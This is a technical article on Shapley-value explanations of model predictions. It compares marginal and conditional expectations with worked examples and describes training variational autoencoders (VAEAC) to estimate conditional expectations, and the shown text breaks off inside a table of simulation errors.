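# Learned generative and surrogate models for estimating conditional expectations in Shapley-value explanations

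## How Shapley explanations treat missing features

A Shapley-value explanation divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for sharing a team's payoff among its players. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, traces its use for explaining predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010. It became popular only after Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave it a general form, called SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Typical uses are in credit scoring and medicine, where people want reasons for a model's output but the model may be too complicated to interpret directly.

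A feature is one input to the model, such as a borrower's average account balance. The predictive model f is the trained model whose predictions need explaining. It takes a complete list x of M feature values and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that the borrower will default. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, and the remaining features count as missing. The value function v(S) is the expected output of f when only the features in S are known. If no features are known, v(∅) is the average prediction over the whole population, and if all are known, v is f(x). These two cases are easy to calculate, but the coalitions in between are difficult.

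### The Shapley formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. To find what one employee contributes, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, then take a weighted average of the differences. Put features in place of employees and the expected prediction in place of profit, and the attribution of feature j is

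$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is the change in the expected output when feature j becomes known and the features in S are already known. The fraction is the weight of S. If the features become known one at a time in random order, this weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. So φ_j is the change in the expected output when feature j becomes known, averaged over all orders.

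Three features can be added in six orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the weights for one feature's Shapley value in this case in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. The empty coalition gets 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions gets 1/6, and the coalition of both other features gets 1/3. Each coalition size has the same total weight, so a coalition gets more weight when there are fewer of its size.

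Shapley attributions have four properties, and no other way of dividing the payoff has them all.

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of several value functions, the attributions are the same weighted sum. The explanation of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees.

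All four are statements about v. They do not settle how to compute v, and that choice can change the attributions a great deal.

### Marginal and conditional expectations

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. To estimate v(S), an analyst therefore usually draws many values for the missing features, runs f on each completed input and averages the outputs. The estimate depends on the distribution from which those values are drawn. In the notation used here, x_S denotes the known values, a capital X denotes features drawn at random, and a bar marks the features outside S.

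The marginal expectation draws the missing features without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional expectation draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference between marginal and conditional expectations on a small table of data with three features, where only the first feature is known and its value is 1. The marginal expectation is the average of f over all rows after replacing each row's first entry with 1. The conditional expectation is the average of f over only the rows whose first entry is already 1.

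The marginal and conditional calculations agree if the known and missing features are independent. If the features are dependent, the marginal calculation can create rows that could never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. To make it computable, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal expectation. This shortcut has been very influential. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all popular software packages estimate only marginal Shapley values.

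### A worked example with two features

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, each have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The predictive model is f(x) = x1, which ignores x2, and the observation to explain is (2, 2). The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 2.

When x1 is known, f is known too, so v({1}) = 2 under either expectation. When only x2 is known, the marginal expectation averages over x1's overall distribution, whose mean is 0, so v({2}) = 0. The conditional expectation averages over the values x1 takes when x2 = 2, which tend to be high. For standard normal features, the mean of x1 given x2 is the correlation times x2, so v({2}) = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

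| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 |

With two features there are only two orders, each with weight 1/2, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr)$$

and likewise for φ2 with the indices exchanged. The marginal version gives φ1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 and φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0. The conditional version gives φ1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2 and φ2 = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8. Both pairs add up to 2, as efficiency requires.

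For a linear model β1x1 + β2x2 with standardised features and correlation ρ, Rozenfeld derives the attribution for the first feature as β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2). Setting β1 = 1, β2 = 0, ρ = 0.8 and x1 = x2 = 2 gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which confirms the conditional result.

The feature x2 receives 0.8 even though f never uses it, because x2 carries information about x1. If x2 becomes known first, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 1.6, and x1 adds only the last 0.4. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same model with two binary features that are always equal and take each value with probability 1/2. For the observation (1, 1), the conditional version gives each feature 1/4, while the marginal version gives 1/2 to the first and nothing to the second.

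This does not break the dummy property, because that property concerns v, and in the conditional version x2 changes v even though it does not change f. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give this kind of credit, and Janzing and colleagues think it should not.

Marginal draws in this example can also fall far from the data. When x2 is 2, x1 has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it nearly always lies between 0.4 and 2.8, but half of the marginal draws of x1 are below 0. This is harmless when f(x) = x1, but a flexible model may give erratic predictions for feature combinations that were absent from its training data.

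### Why a table of data does not supply the conditional expectation

The value 1.6 was calculated from a known correlation and a known distribution, but in practice an analyst has only a table of past observations. The obvious method is to average f over the rows that exactly match the known features. This average converges to the right answer as the number of matching rows grows.

Usually, though, there are hardly any matching rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Few people, if any, will have exactly that height, so the average may rest on the single person whose prediction is being explained. Adding more known features makes matches rarer still. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) used exact matching on a survey of drug consumption, but they note that this was possible only because the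 data had few features (ten), all of them binary.

Accepting near matches helps, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose the table for the two-feature example has 1,000 rows. None will have x2 exactly equal to 2. About 11 will have x2 between 1.9 and 2.1, and the average of x1 over so few rows will typically differ from the correct value of 1.6 by almost 0.2. Widening the range to between 1 and 3 brings in about 157 rows and makes the average much steadier, but shifts it to around 1.2 because most of those rows have x2 well below 2.

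The number of coalitions is also a difficulty, because M features have 2^M of them, and all except the empty and full ones need an estimate. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, and the 28 features of a mortgage-default data set that Aas and colleagues analyse give about 268 million. Kernel SHAP, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids the full sum by computing the attributions from a sample of coalitions, but it still needs a value of v(S) for each coalition in the sample.

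### Ways of estimating the conditional expectation

Aas and colleagues proposed several estimators that do not need a neural network. The simplest assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The missing features then have a normal distribution too, and its mean depends only on the means and covariances of the features, both easy to estimate from the training data. For one missing feature a and one known feature b, the formula is

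$$\mathbb{E}[X_a\mid X_b=x_b]=m_a+\frac{c_{ab}}{s_b^2}\,(x_b-m_b)$$

where m_a and m_b are the two means, c_ab is the covariance of the features and s_b² is the variance of the known one. With more features, matrices of covariances take the place of the single numbers. In the running example the mean is 0 + (0.8/1) × (2 − 0) = 1.6. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps the observed distribution of each single feature and assumes normality only for the way the features depend on one another.

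Their empirical estimator, a kernel method, avoids such assumptions. It measures how far each training row is from the observation on the known features and gives closer rows more weight. It then fills in the missing features with each row's values and takes the weighted average of f. The bandwidth parameter controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A small bandwidth gives noisy estimates because they rely on a few close rows, while a large one gives biased estimates because it includes distant rows. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the method approaches the marginal calculation.

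Aas and colleagues tested these estimators on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, the independence assumption did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, the average absolute error in the attributions was 1.182 under independence, 0.377 for the Gaussian estimator and 0.307 for the kernel estimator. The lowest error, 0.199, came from a combination that used the kernel estimator when three or fewer features were known and the Gaussian estimator otherwise, because the kernel estimator gets worse as the number of known features grows. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this threshold ad hoc. These errors count against the independence assumption only if the goal is to estimate conditional Shapley values.

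Frye and colleagues used neural networks to address the problem in two ways. One is to train a conditional generative model that, for any coalition, samples plausible values of the missing features given the known ones. The analyst runs f on each completed input and averages the results. In the running example, a good generative model would sample values of x1 around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the average of 100 of them would usually fall within about 0.1 of the right answer.

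The other way is to skip the missing features and regress f(x) on the known ones. This works because, of all functions of x_S, the conditional expectation predicts f(x) with the smallest mean squared error, so a regression that minimises squared error estimates v(S) directly. In the example, regressing x1 on x2 gives the line 0.8 × x2, which equals 1.6 at x2 = 2.

An analyst can fit a different regression model for each coalition (separate regression) or train a single regression model, called a surrogate, that directly predicts the expected output for any coalition. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds of regression with the older estimators and with generative models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables,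 to the same regressions.

Chen and colleagues consider generative and surrogate models more promising because these learned methods do not require normally distributed features or a hand-picked measure of distance. But their flexibility makes them harder to trust, since their estimates can almost never be compared with the true v(S) outside simulations. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. It underfits when it is too simple, or has trained too little, to capture a real pattern. Held-out data are observations that the analyst keeps out of training to test the model on new cases.

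## Choosing between marginal and conditional expectations

The choice between marginal and conditional expectations comes before any training, because an estimator's accuracy can only be measured against a target. In the running example, an estimate of 0 for v({2}) is exact if the target is the marginal expectation, but off by 1.6 if the target is the conditional one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes this choice as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley explanation.

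Recent papers disagree about which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal version has become dominant in recent work. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region of feature space in which real data lie.

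### Models that agree on the data

The first argument for the conditional version, from Frye and colleagues, concerns different models that agree on every real observation. When features determine one another, many different formulas can produce the same predictions. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which x1 and x2 record one quantity in different units, so x1 is always twice x2. The formulas 10x1 + x2 and x1 + 19x2 then both equal 21x2 on every row that can occur.

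Suppose both features average zero and the prediction for the observation (2, 1) is 21. The marginal version gives 20 to x1 and 1 to x2 under the first formula, but 2 to x1 and 19 to x2 under the second. The conditional version gives each feature 10.5 under both formulas, because either feature alone determines the prediction.

Conditional explanations average f only over rows that can occur, so two models that agree on those rows get the same conditional explanations. Marginal explanations also depend on f's output for rows that cannot occur, and a developer can exploit this. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can replace sex in the formula with a function of those features. The predictions for rows that can occur stay the same, but the marginal attribution for sex falls to zero.

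Using census records of about 49,000 Americans, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the entry for sex. The fine-tuned model agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate on test data. Its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional attributions, which they computed with a generative model, were similar for the two networks.

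How much this counts against the marginal version depends on what an auditor wants to know. The zero fairly describes the new network, whose output barely responds to the entry for sex when the other entries stay fixed. But nearly all the network's decisions were the same as before, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that they had become less related to sex.

### Predictions for impossible inputs

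The second argument is that marginal sampling runs f on inputs that f has learned nothing about. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that marginal sampling can combine "never married" with "husband" on the census data. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) raises the same objection for malware classifiers, because marginal sampling combines groups of features from different programs into files that nobody would produce.

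Frye and colleagues tested whether this leads to wrong explanations, using synthetic data with known correct explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, which is either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an outlier detector built from random trees, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

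The errors come from how marginal sampling fills in the missing features. Suppose the known features are all close to 1. Marginal sampling takes the rest from a random row, and in about half of the rows the hidden value is 0. In those cases, the completed input mixes zeros and ones, so it looks like an outlier even if the known features are ordinary. Poor estimation cannot explain the difference, because Frye and colleagues sampled from the true distributions in both versions. However, the test is extreme, since all 20 features are almost copies of each other and a point counts as an outlier precisely when it breaks this dependence.

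Zhao and colleagues measured how often marginal sampling produces rows outside the data distribution on two real data sets, hourly bicycle rentals (11 features) and census incomes. They created artificial rows by keeping some features of a real row and filling in the others. They then trained a classifier to distinguish real rows, labelled 1, from artificial rows filled in uniformly at random, labelled 0. The classifier's score approximates the probability that a row is real, and they counted a row as out of distribution if its score was below 0.3. They used the classifier to score rows produced by four ways of filling in the missing features.

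| Source of the missing values | Bike-sharing | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Another row, all taken together (marginal) | 0.538 | 0.448 |
| One fixed reference row | 0.666 | 0.756 |
| A different random row for each feature | 0.757 | 0.690 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.866 | 0.901 |

Marginal sampling did best of the four, yet about half of its rows still looked unrealistic. The exact rates depend on the threshold, and a rare but genuine observation could also score low, because a low score means only that real rows are scarce in that region. The rates also do not measure how much harm the artificial rows do, which depends on how f behaves on them, and a linear model may behave perfectly well.

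### The case for the marginal expectation

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version confuses observing a feature with setting it. In the running example, observing that x2 = 2 is evidence about x1, but setting x2 to 2 is not, and it doesn't change the output of f. A program's inputs cause its output in a technical sense, and the way to measure the effect of some inputs is to set them and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what the marginal expectation does.

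The argument does not require a theory of how the features affect one another in the world, because it concerns the program's numerical inputs, not the person or object they describe. If it is right, a better estimator of the conditional expectation makes explanations worse. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage researchers from "improving" SHAP in this way.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that people who rely on the Shapley properties usually want them to hold for f and not only for v. If the dummy property holds for f, x2 cannot receive 0.8 in the running example. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven. If the developers had deliberately excluded one of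 those seven, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

Another of their examples, which is harder to accept, uses f = 100x + y and data containing only the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises f by 1, but y's conditional attribution is about 16.1 for the observation (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). The attribution falls as y rises because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which makes the prediction high. This is a reasonable account of what knowing y implies about the prediction, but it has the wrong sign as an account of how f uses y.

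Some of their objections are weaker. They report that the conditional version also violates linearity, but their example leaves out the unused feature when explaining each part of a model and includes it when explaining the sum. With the same features throughout, the attributions add up. Their example against symmetry uses independent features, so it applies equally to the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average should receive more credit anyway. Some of the credit for unused features in the diabetes model may come from the estimator, which averages over exact or near matches and so works badly when data are sparse.

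*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the table in the running example gains a third feature, x3, an exact copy of x2. Neither f nor the prediction changes, but x1's conditional attribution falls from 1.2 to 0.93. x2 and x3 receive 0.53 each, which together is more than the 0.8 x2 received alone. The marginal attributions remain 2 for x1 and 0 for the others.

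Defenders of the conditional version see credit for unused features as useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received conditional credit although the model never used it, because it is correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use such credit to discover that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers had removed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues concede that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find stand-ins.

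Supporters of the marginal version also have an answer to the complaint about impossible inputs. According to *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), the behaviour of f away from the data is part of what the marginal version is meant to measure, not an approximation error. This is correct by definition, but it will not satisfy a user who wants to understand a prediction about a real person, not what the model would do with an impossible input such as a never-married husband.

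The practical argument for marginal expectations is that they are much easier to estimate. With 1,000 rows, the marginal estimate of v({2}) in the running example is the average of x1 over the whole table, which is typically off by about 0.03. The narrow-window estimate of the conditional expectation is typically off by almost 0.2.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, found a similar gap in a simulation with 500 observations. The model used only one of two features that had a correlation of 0.8, along with a third, independent feature. The unused feature's true importance across the whole data set was 1.28 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal one. For the two correlated features, the 95% confidence intervals for conditional importance contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time, even though the estimator assumed the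 right family of distributions. The marginal intervals contained it at least 90% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on one another for every coalition, while the marginal version forces f to extrapolate. If one feature is the product of two others, for example, almost every marginal draw gives it a value that is not their product. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance. Others have proposed value functions that compromise between the two versions.

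### Which question each version answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the marginal and conditional versions are each right for a different purpose. An explanation can be true to the model, describing how this f responds to its inputs, or true to the data, describing what the features reveal about the outcome. They ran one experiment for each purpose.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is unsurprising because the test changes single inputs and leaves the rest alone, and marginal attributions measure that kind of effect. The test does not show which ranking would help a real applicant whose income and debts change together.

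The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they shared credit with correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal attributions did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. An analyst who can choose the model may therefore not need conditional expectations, even when the aim is to learn about the data.

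Frye and colleagues have more direct evidence that conditional attributions reflect the information in the data. On their drug-consumption survey, they trained a new random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and used each forest's accuracy as its coalition's value. The resulting attributions agreed with the conditional attributions for the original forest.

I find no sign in these experiments that either version is better for every purpose. Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, also treats the two as different quantities.

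The marginal version suits questions about how the output changes when someone sets certain inputs and the others vary as usual, while the conditional version suits questions about how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the values of certain features. Readers can't tell from a chart of attributions which version it shows, so authors who present Shapley values should say which one they computed, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends.

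Choosing the right version does not guarantee that the explanation will help anyone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed explanations from eight versions of the Shapley value to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. No version made their decisions more accurate. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating to about 1.6 times those without an explanation, compared with 1.1 times for the marginal version. Their conditional version gave more weight to nearby rows instead of using a trained network, so a better estimator might do better.

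Many analysts do not need a learned estimator. Random rows from the table are enough for the marginal version, or when the features are independent. Exact matching can work for a few binary features. If f is linear and the features are Gaussian, v(S) is f evaluated with each missing feature at its conditional mean, which the Gaussian formula gives. A learned estimator is worthwhile when the analyst wants to know what the features reveal about the prediction, the features are clearly dependent, and there are too many of them or their distribution is too irregular for these simpler methods.

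## Training a generative model to fill in missing features

A conditional generative model samples many values for the missing features instead of making a single best guess. A single guess would give the wrong average whenever f is curved. If the model in the running example were f(x) = x1² instead of x1, filling in the conditional mean of 1.6 would give 2.56, but the true conditional expectation is 1.6² + 0.6² = 2.92.

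Training a separate generator for each coalition quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC) is a single model that handles every coalition. Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov (2018) introduced it in *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* to fill in missing parts of tables and images. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) adapted it to estimate Shapley values in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*.

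### The parts of a VAEAC

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a row of data into a short list of numbers, called the latent variable z, and the decoder turns z back into a row. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for z instead of a single value, so different draws of z lead to different rows. Training determines what the numbers in z represent. In a table of body measurements, for example, one of them might represent overall size.

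A VAEAC has two encoders and one decoder. The full encoder receives the complete row and is used only in training. The masked encoder receives the known features and a list of which features are missing. Each encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in z. The decoder receives z, the known features and the same list, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every missing continuous feature.

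Once z is fixed, the decoder draws each missing feature independently. The features can still depend on one another because z determines all their means and standard deviations. Over many draws of z, the output follows a mixture of normal distributions, which can approximate any smooth distribution.

Neural networks usually need inputs of fixed length, but the number of known features varies. VAEAC therefore replaces each missing value with a zero and adds a mask, a row of ones and zeros in which 1 marks a missing feature. The mask distinguishes a missing value from an observed zero. Skip connections, which link the masked encoder directly to the decoder, carry details of the known features without passing through z. Ivanov and colleagues found that these connections improved the fit.

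### One step of training

Training uses rows whose values are already available, hides some of them, and checks how well the model restores them. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training rows (64 in Olsen and colleagues' experiments), draw a random coalition for each row, and hide the features outside it.
2. Pass the complete row to the full encoder and the partly hidden row to the masked encoder. Each outputs a distribution for z.
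3. Draw z from the full encoder's distribution and pass it to the decoder along with the known features.
4. Compute a score that rises when the decoder gives the hidden values a high probability and falls when the two encoders disagree.
5. Adjust the weights of all three networks slightly to raise the score.

The draw in step 3 is random, which would normally make it hard to calculate how a change in the encoder's weights affects the score. The reparameterisation trick solves this by computing z as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number from a standard normal distribution. The random number doesn't depend on the weights, so z varies smoothly with them.

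Training draws new coalitions in each epoch (a full pass through the training rows), so the same row may have x1 hidden in one epoch and x2 in the next.

### What the score rewards

Let q be the distribution from the full encoder, r the one from the masked encoder and p the one from the decoder. The score for one row and one coalition is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x,\bar S)}\bigl[\log p(x_{\bar S}\mid z,x_S,\bar S)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,\bar S)\,\big\|\,r(z\mid x_S,\bar S)\bigr)$$

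The first term rewards the decoder for giving the hidden values a high probability. Suppose a training row in the running example is (1.7, 2.0) and x1 is hidden. A decoder that ignores x2 and outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a log probability density of −2.36. One that outputs the correct conditional mean of 1.6 and standard deviation of 0.6 gets −0.42.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if the two encoders produce the same distribution. For example, when z is a single number, the penalty is about 0.82 if the full encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the masked encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

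Without this penalty, the full encoder could copy the hidden values into z for the decoder to read off. Training would appear to succeed, but the model would be useless for explanations, where z has to come from the masked encoder. The penalty discourages the full encoder from putting anything into z that the masked encoder cannot predict from the known features.

The score is called the variational lower bound because it can never exceed the log probability that the finished model gives to the hidden values. Maximising that probability directly would require averaging over every possible z, which is too expensive. The two quantities are related by

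$$\log \hat p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=\mathcal{L}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,\bar S)\,\big\|\,\hat p(z\mid x,\bar S)\bigr)$$

where hats mark distributions implied by the masked encoder and decoder together. A divergence is never negative, so raising the score raises a guaranteed minimum for the log probability.

The score does not prevent the masked encoder's means and standard deviations from drifting towards infinity, and Ivanov and colleagues saw z grow slowly during training. They added two weak penalties, equivalent to prior distributions on those means and standard deviations. In Olsen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a mean μ is μ²/(2 × 10⁸), so a mean of 10 gives a penalty of almost zero and a mean of 10,000 gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty on a standard deviation is smallest at 1 and also weak at other values.

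The score does not include the predictive model f, so training does not prioritize the features that f relies on over those it ignores. A good score therefore does not guarantee an accurate v(S).

### Filling in one feature out of three

Olsen and colleagues illustrate the finished model with three continuous features and the coalition S = {1, 3}, so only x2 is missing. The example here follows their steps with invented numbers. Suppose the observation to explain is (4, 7, 1).

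The masked encoder receives the row (4, 0, 1) and the mask (0, 1, 0), but not the true value of x2, which is 7. If z has two numbers, the masked encoder might output means of 0.3 and −1.1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8. A draw from these distributions might give z = (0.6, −0.9).

The decoder takes this z, the known features and the mask, and might output a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 for x2. A draw from that distribution might be 6.8, so the completed row would be (4, 6.8, 1), with the known features unchanged.

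Repeating this K times, with a new z each time, gives K completed rows and the estimate

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

The same networks handle the other coalitions with a different mask. Only the empty and full coalitions do not need the generator.

### Categorical features and gaps in the data

Many tables contain both numerical and categorical features. For a feature with three categories, VAEAC's encoders receive (0, 1, 0) if the value is the second category and (0, 0, 0) if the feature is hidden. The decoder outputs a probability for each category, and the model samples one category from these probabilities.

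The Gaussian, copula and kernel estimators do not handle categorical features directly, so an analyst may have to leave out important ones. Olsen and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts the age of abalones, a type of sea snail, from their measurements and sex (female, male or infant). An earlier analysis of the same data left out sex because its method could not handle it. But sex received the largest attribution for one of the three snails whose explanations Olsen and colleagues show.

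The decoder may also generate impossible values for continuous features, such as a negative weight for a snail, because a normal distribution extends below zero. Olsen and colleagues suggest taking logarithms of strictly positive features before training. For a feature confined to an interval, they suggest rescaling it to between 0 and 1 and then applying the logit function, which maps that range onto the whole number line.

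VAEAC can also train on rows with missing entries. It always treats these entries as hidden and leaves them out of the score because there are no true values to compare with. The full encoder receives a second mask that distinguishes missing entries from values hidden on purpose. Ivanov and colleagues tested this by deleting half of all values from five public data sets. VAEAC restored the deleted values more accurately than three other methods on four of the data sets and tied for first on the fifth. However, the test scored the average or most frequent value of ten draws, so it is weak evidence of whether the draws had the right spread.

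A missing value in the observation being explained is harder to handle, because the fact that it is missing may be informative. If people with high incomes often leave the income question blank, a blank suggests a high income, but the standard masked encoder cannot distinguish a blank from a feature outside the coalition. Olsen and colleagues suggested giving the masked encoder the second mask as well, but did not test this.

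### A generator that rebuilds the whole row

The generator that Frye and colleagues used for their census and abalone explanations is a close relative of VAEAC. It also has a full encoder, a masked encoder and a decoder, but the decoder receives only z and regenerates every feature, including the known ones. Its score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\big\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)$$

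The first two terms work as in VAEAC, except that the first now covers the whole row. The third term, weighted by β, pulls the full encoder's output towards a standard normal distribution so that similar rows get similar values of z. Frye and colleagues mark hidden features with −1, a value that never occurs in their data, instead of using a separate mask.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) object in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the regenerated features may not match the known ones. They trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and used it to complete partly hidden pictures. The samples changed parts that had been visible, such as a bird's colour and one of a dog's ears. A photograph has thousands of values to preserve, so the problem may be smaller for a table with ten features.

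But even a small mismatch changes the attributions. In the running example, v({1}) should be exactly 2, because f(x) = x1 and x1 is known. If the regenerated values of x1 average 1.9, then v({1}) falls to 1.9, φ1 falls from 1.2 to 1.15, and φ2 rises from 0.8 to 0.85. The attributions still add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

Copying the known values back into each sample fixes this example but not the general problem, because the decoder may have generated missing values that fit slightly different known ones. VAEAC reduces this risk by giving the known features directly to the decoder.

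### Choosing which features to hide

The masking scheme is the probability distribution from which training draws its coalitions. A single model with limited capacity cannot be equally accurate for every coalition, and the masking scheme determines which coalitions it trains on most. The scheme should give some probability to every coalition that the explanation will use.

VAEAC's default is uniform masking, which hides each feature with probability one half and so makes all coalitions equally likely. With five features, every coalition comes up often during training. With 250 features, however, 99.8% of coalitions have between 101 and 149 known features, and a coalition with only three almost never comes up. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so most of the weight falls on coalitions much smaller or larger than those seen in training.

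With this many features, an analyst can compute v(S) only for a sample of coalitions. Olsen and colleagues therefore draw the sample before training and hide features according to it. A coalition that appears twice as often as another in the sample also appears twice as often in training. However, with this matched masking, the generator is not trained on coalitions outside the sample, so an analyst who later draws a new sample may need to train it again.

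### Accuracy in simulations

Olsen and colleagues tested VAEAC on simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional expectations. The features came from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and strictly positive, and f was a random forest with 500 trees. The table shows the mean absolute error of the Shapley values. With 25 or more features, they computed these values from 1,000 sampled coalitions.

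| Features | Training rows | VAEAC, uniform masking | VAEAC, matched masking | Gaussian | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0492 | – | 0.0534 | 0.0568 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.0239 | – | 0.0426 | 0.0473 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.0272 | 0.0297 | 0.0357 | 0.0373 |
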